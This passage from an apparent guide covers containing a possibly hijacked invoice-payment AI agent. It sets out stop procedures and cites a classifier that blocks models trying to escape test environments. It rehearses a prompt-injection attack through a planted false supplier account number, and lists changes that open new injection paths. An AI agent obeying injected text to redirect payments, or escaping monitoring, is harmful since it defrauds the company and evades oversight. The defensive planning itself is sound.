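| Accounts manager | Cancel scheduled payments and call the bank | A payment may be fraudulent |
| IT staff on call | Revoke the agent's credentials and end its runs | The agent may be under someone else's control |
| Monitoring software | Block a call, end the run and alert a person | The agent breaks a fixed rule |

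Revoking the agent's credentials doesn't cancel payments it has already scheduled. The bank will still send them on the due date unless someone cancels them, so the manager can't wait for IT to finish revoking access before acting. An agent that runs at night also needs someone on call then, or it should schedule payments only during office hours.

The monitoring software can react faster than any person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. An accounts department can use simpler triggers, such as any attempt to write to the bank-details table. False alarms will sometimes stop legitimate work, but each payment already includes a two-day wait,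 so an hour's pause rarely makes one late.

Restarting should take more effort than stopping. Someone other than the person who runs the agent should approve it, after finding the cause.

### Rehearse a hijack

The agencies recommend testing the procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from a hijacked agent. For the invoice company, the rehearsal could start with a false account number in a supplier record and an invoice that matches it. The payment software knows about the test and will refuse the payment, but the clerks don't. The company then times each step:

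1. Someone notices and pauses the agent's payments.
2. IT revokes the credentials and tries to use the old ones, to confirm that they no longer work.
3. An investigator uses the log to list every action the agent took after reading the planted record.
4. The manager cancels the affected payments, and staff restore the old account number from the database's history.
5. Staff call the suppliers concerned, using phone numbers recorded before the attack.
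6. The team restarts the agent from an approved version, with drafts only.

The most useful result is how long it takes someone to notice. If the clerks take three weeks, the company can use three weeks in its loss calculation instead of the invented five. If nobody notices, the company should end the exercise after a fixed period and withdraw the payment authority until the company has a better alarm.

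The company should hold one rehearsal while the person who usually handles such problems is on holiday. Another should simulate a problem without an attacker, such as an agent that keeps resubmitting a refused payment. Staff who have practised only for hostile emails might spend hours looking for an email that doesn't exist.

### Changes that require a new map

A company approves an agent's authority for a particular set of tools, sources and permissions. When one of these changes, the approval no longer covers the whole system.

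| Change | What to redo | Until then |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool, or a tool that accepts more | Every path from outside text to that tool, and its possible loss | Leave the tool off |
| A new source, field or data import | The list of people who can write to it | Keep it out of the context |
| A new model, including one the provider uses as a fallback | The attack tests and the success rate | Drafts only |
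| A connection to another agent or a shared memory | Everything that can influence the other agent | Block messages between them |
| A new credential or permission | What each tool can reach | Keep the old one |
| Many more hostile emails, or larger invoices | The expected loss | Keep the grant if its value is still positive |
| A hijack or an unexplained action | The path it took, and similar paths | Drafts only, or stop the agent |

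Small changes are the most likely to be missed. A developer may add a "notes" field to the order search as a convenience for clerks, but if suppliers can write those notes, they have a new way to send text to the agent. Software can catch many such changes by comparing the current tools, fields and permissions with the approved list each night. It can't detect changes outside the company, so the regular review of the whole map is still necessary.

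Going back to drafts while this happens costs only about €250 a week, because clerks spend a little over six hours approving the matching invoices.
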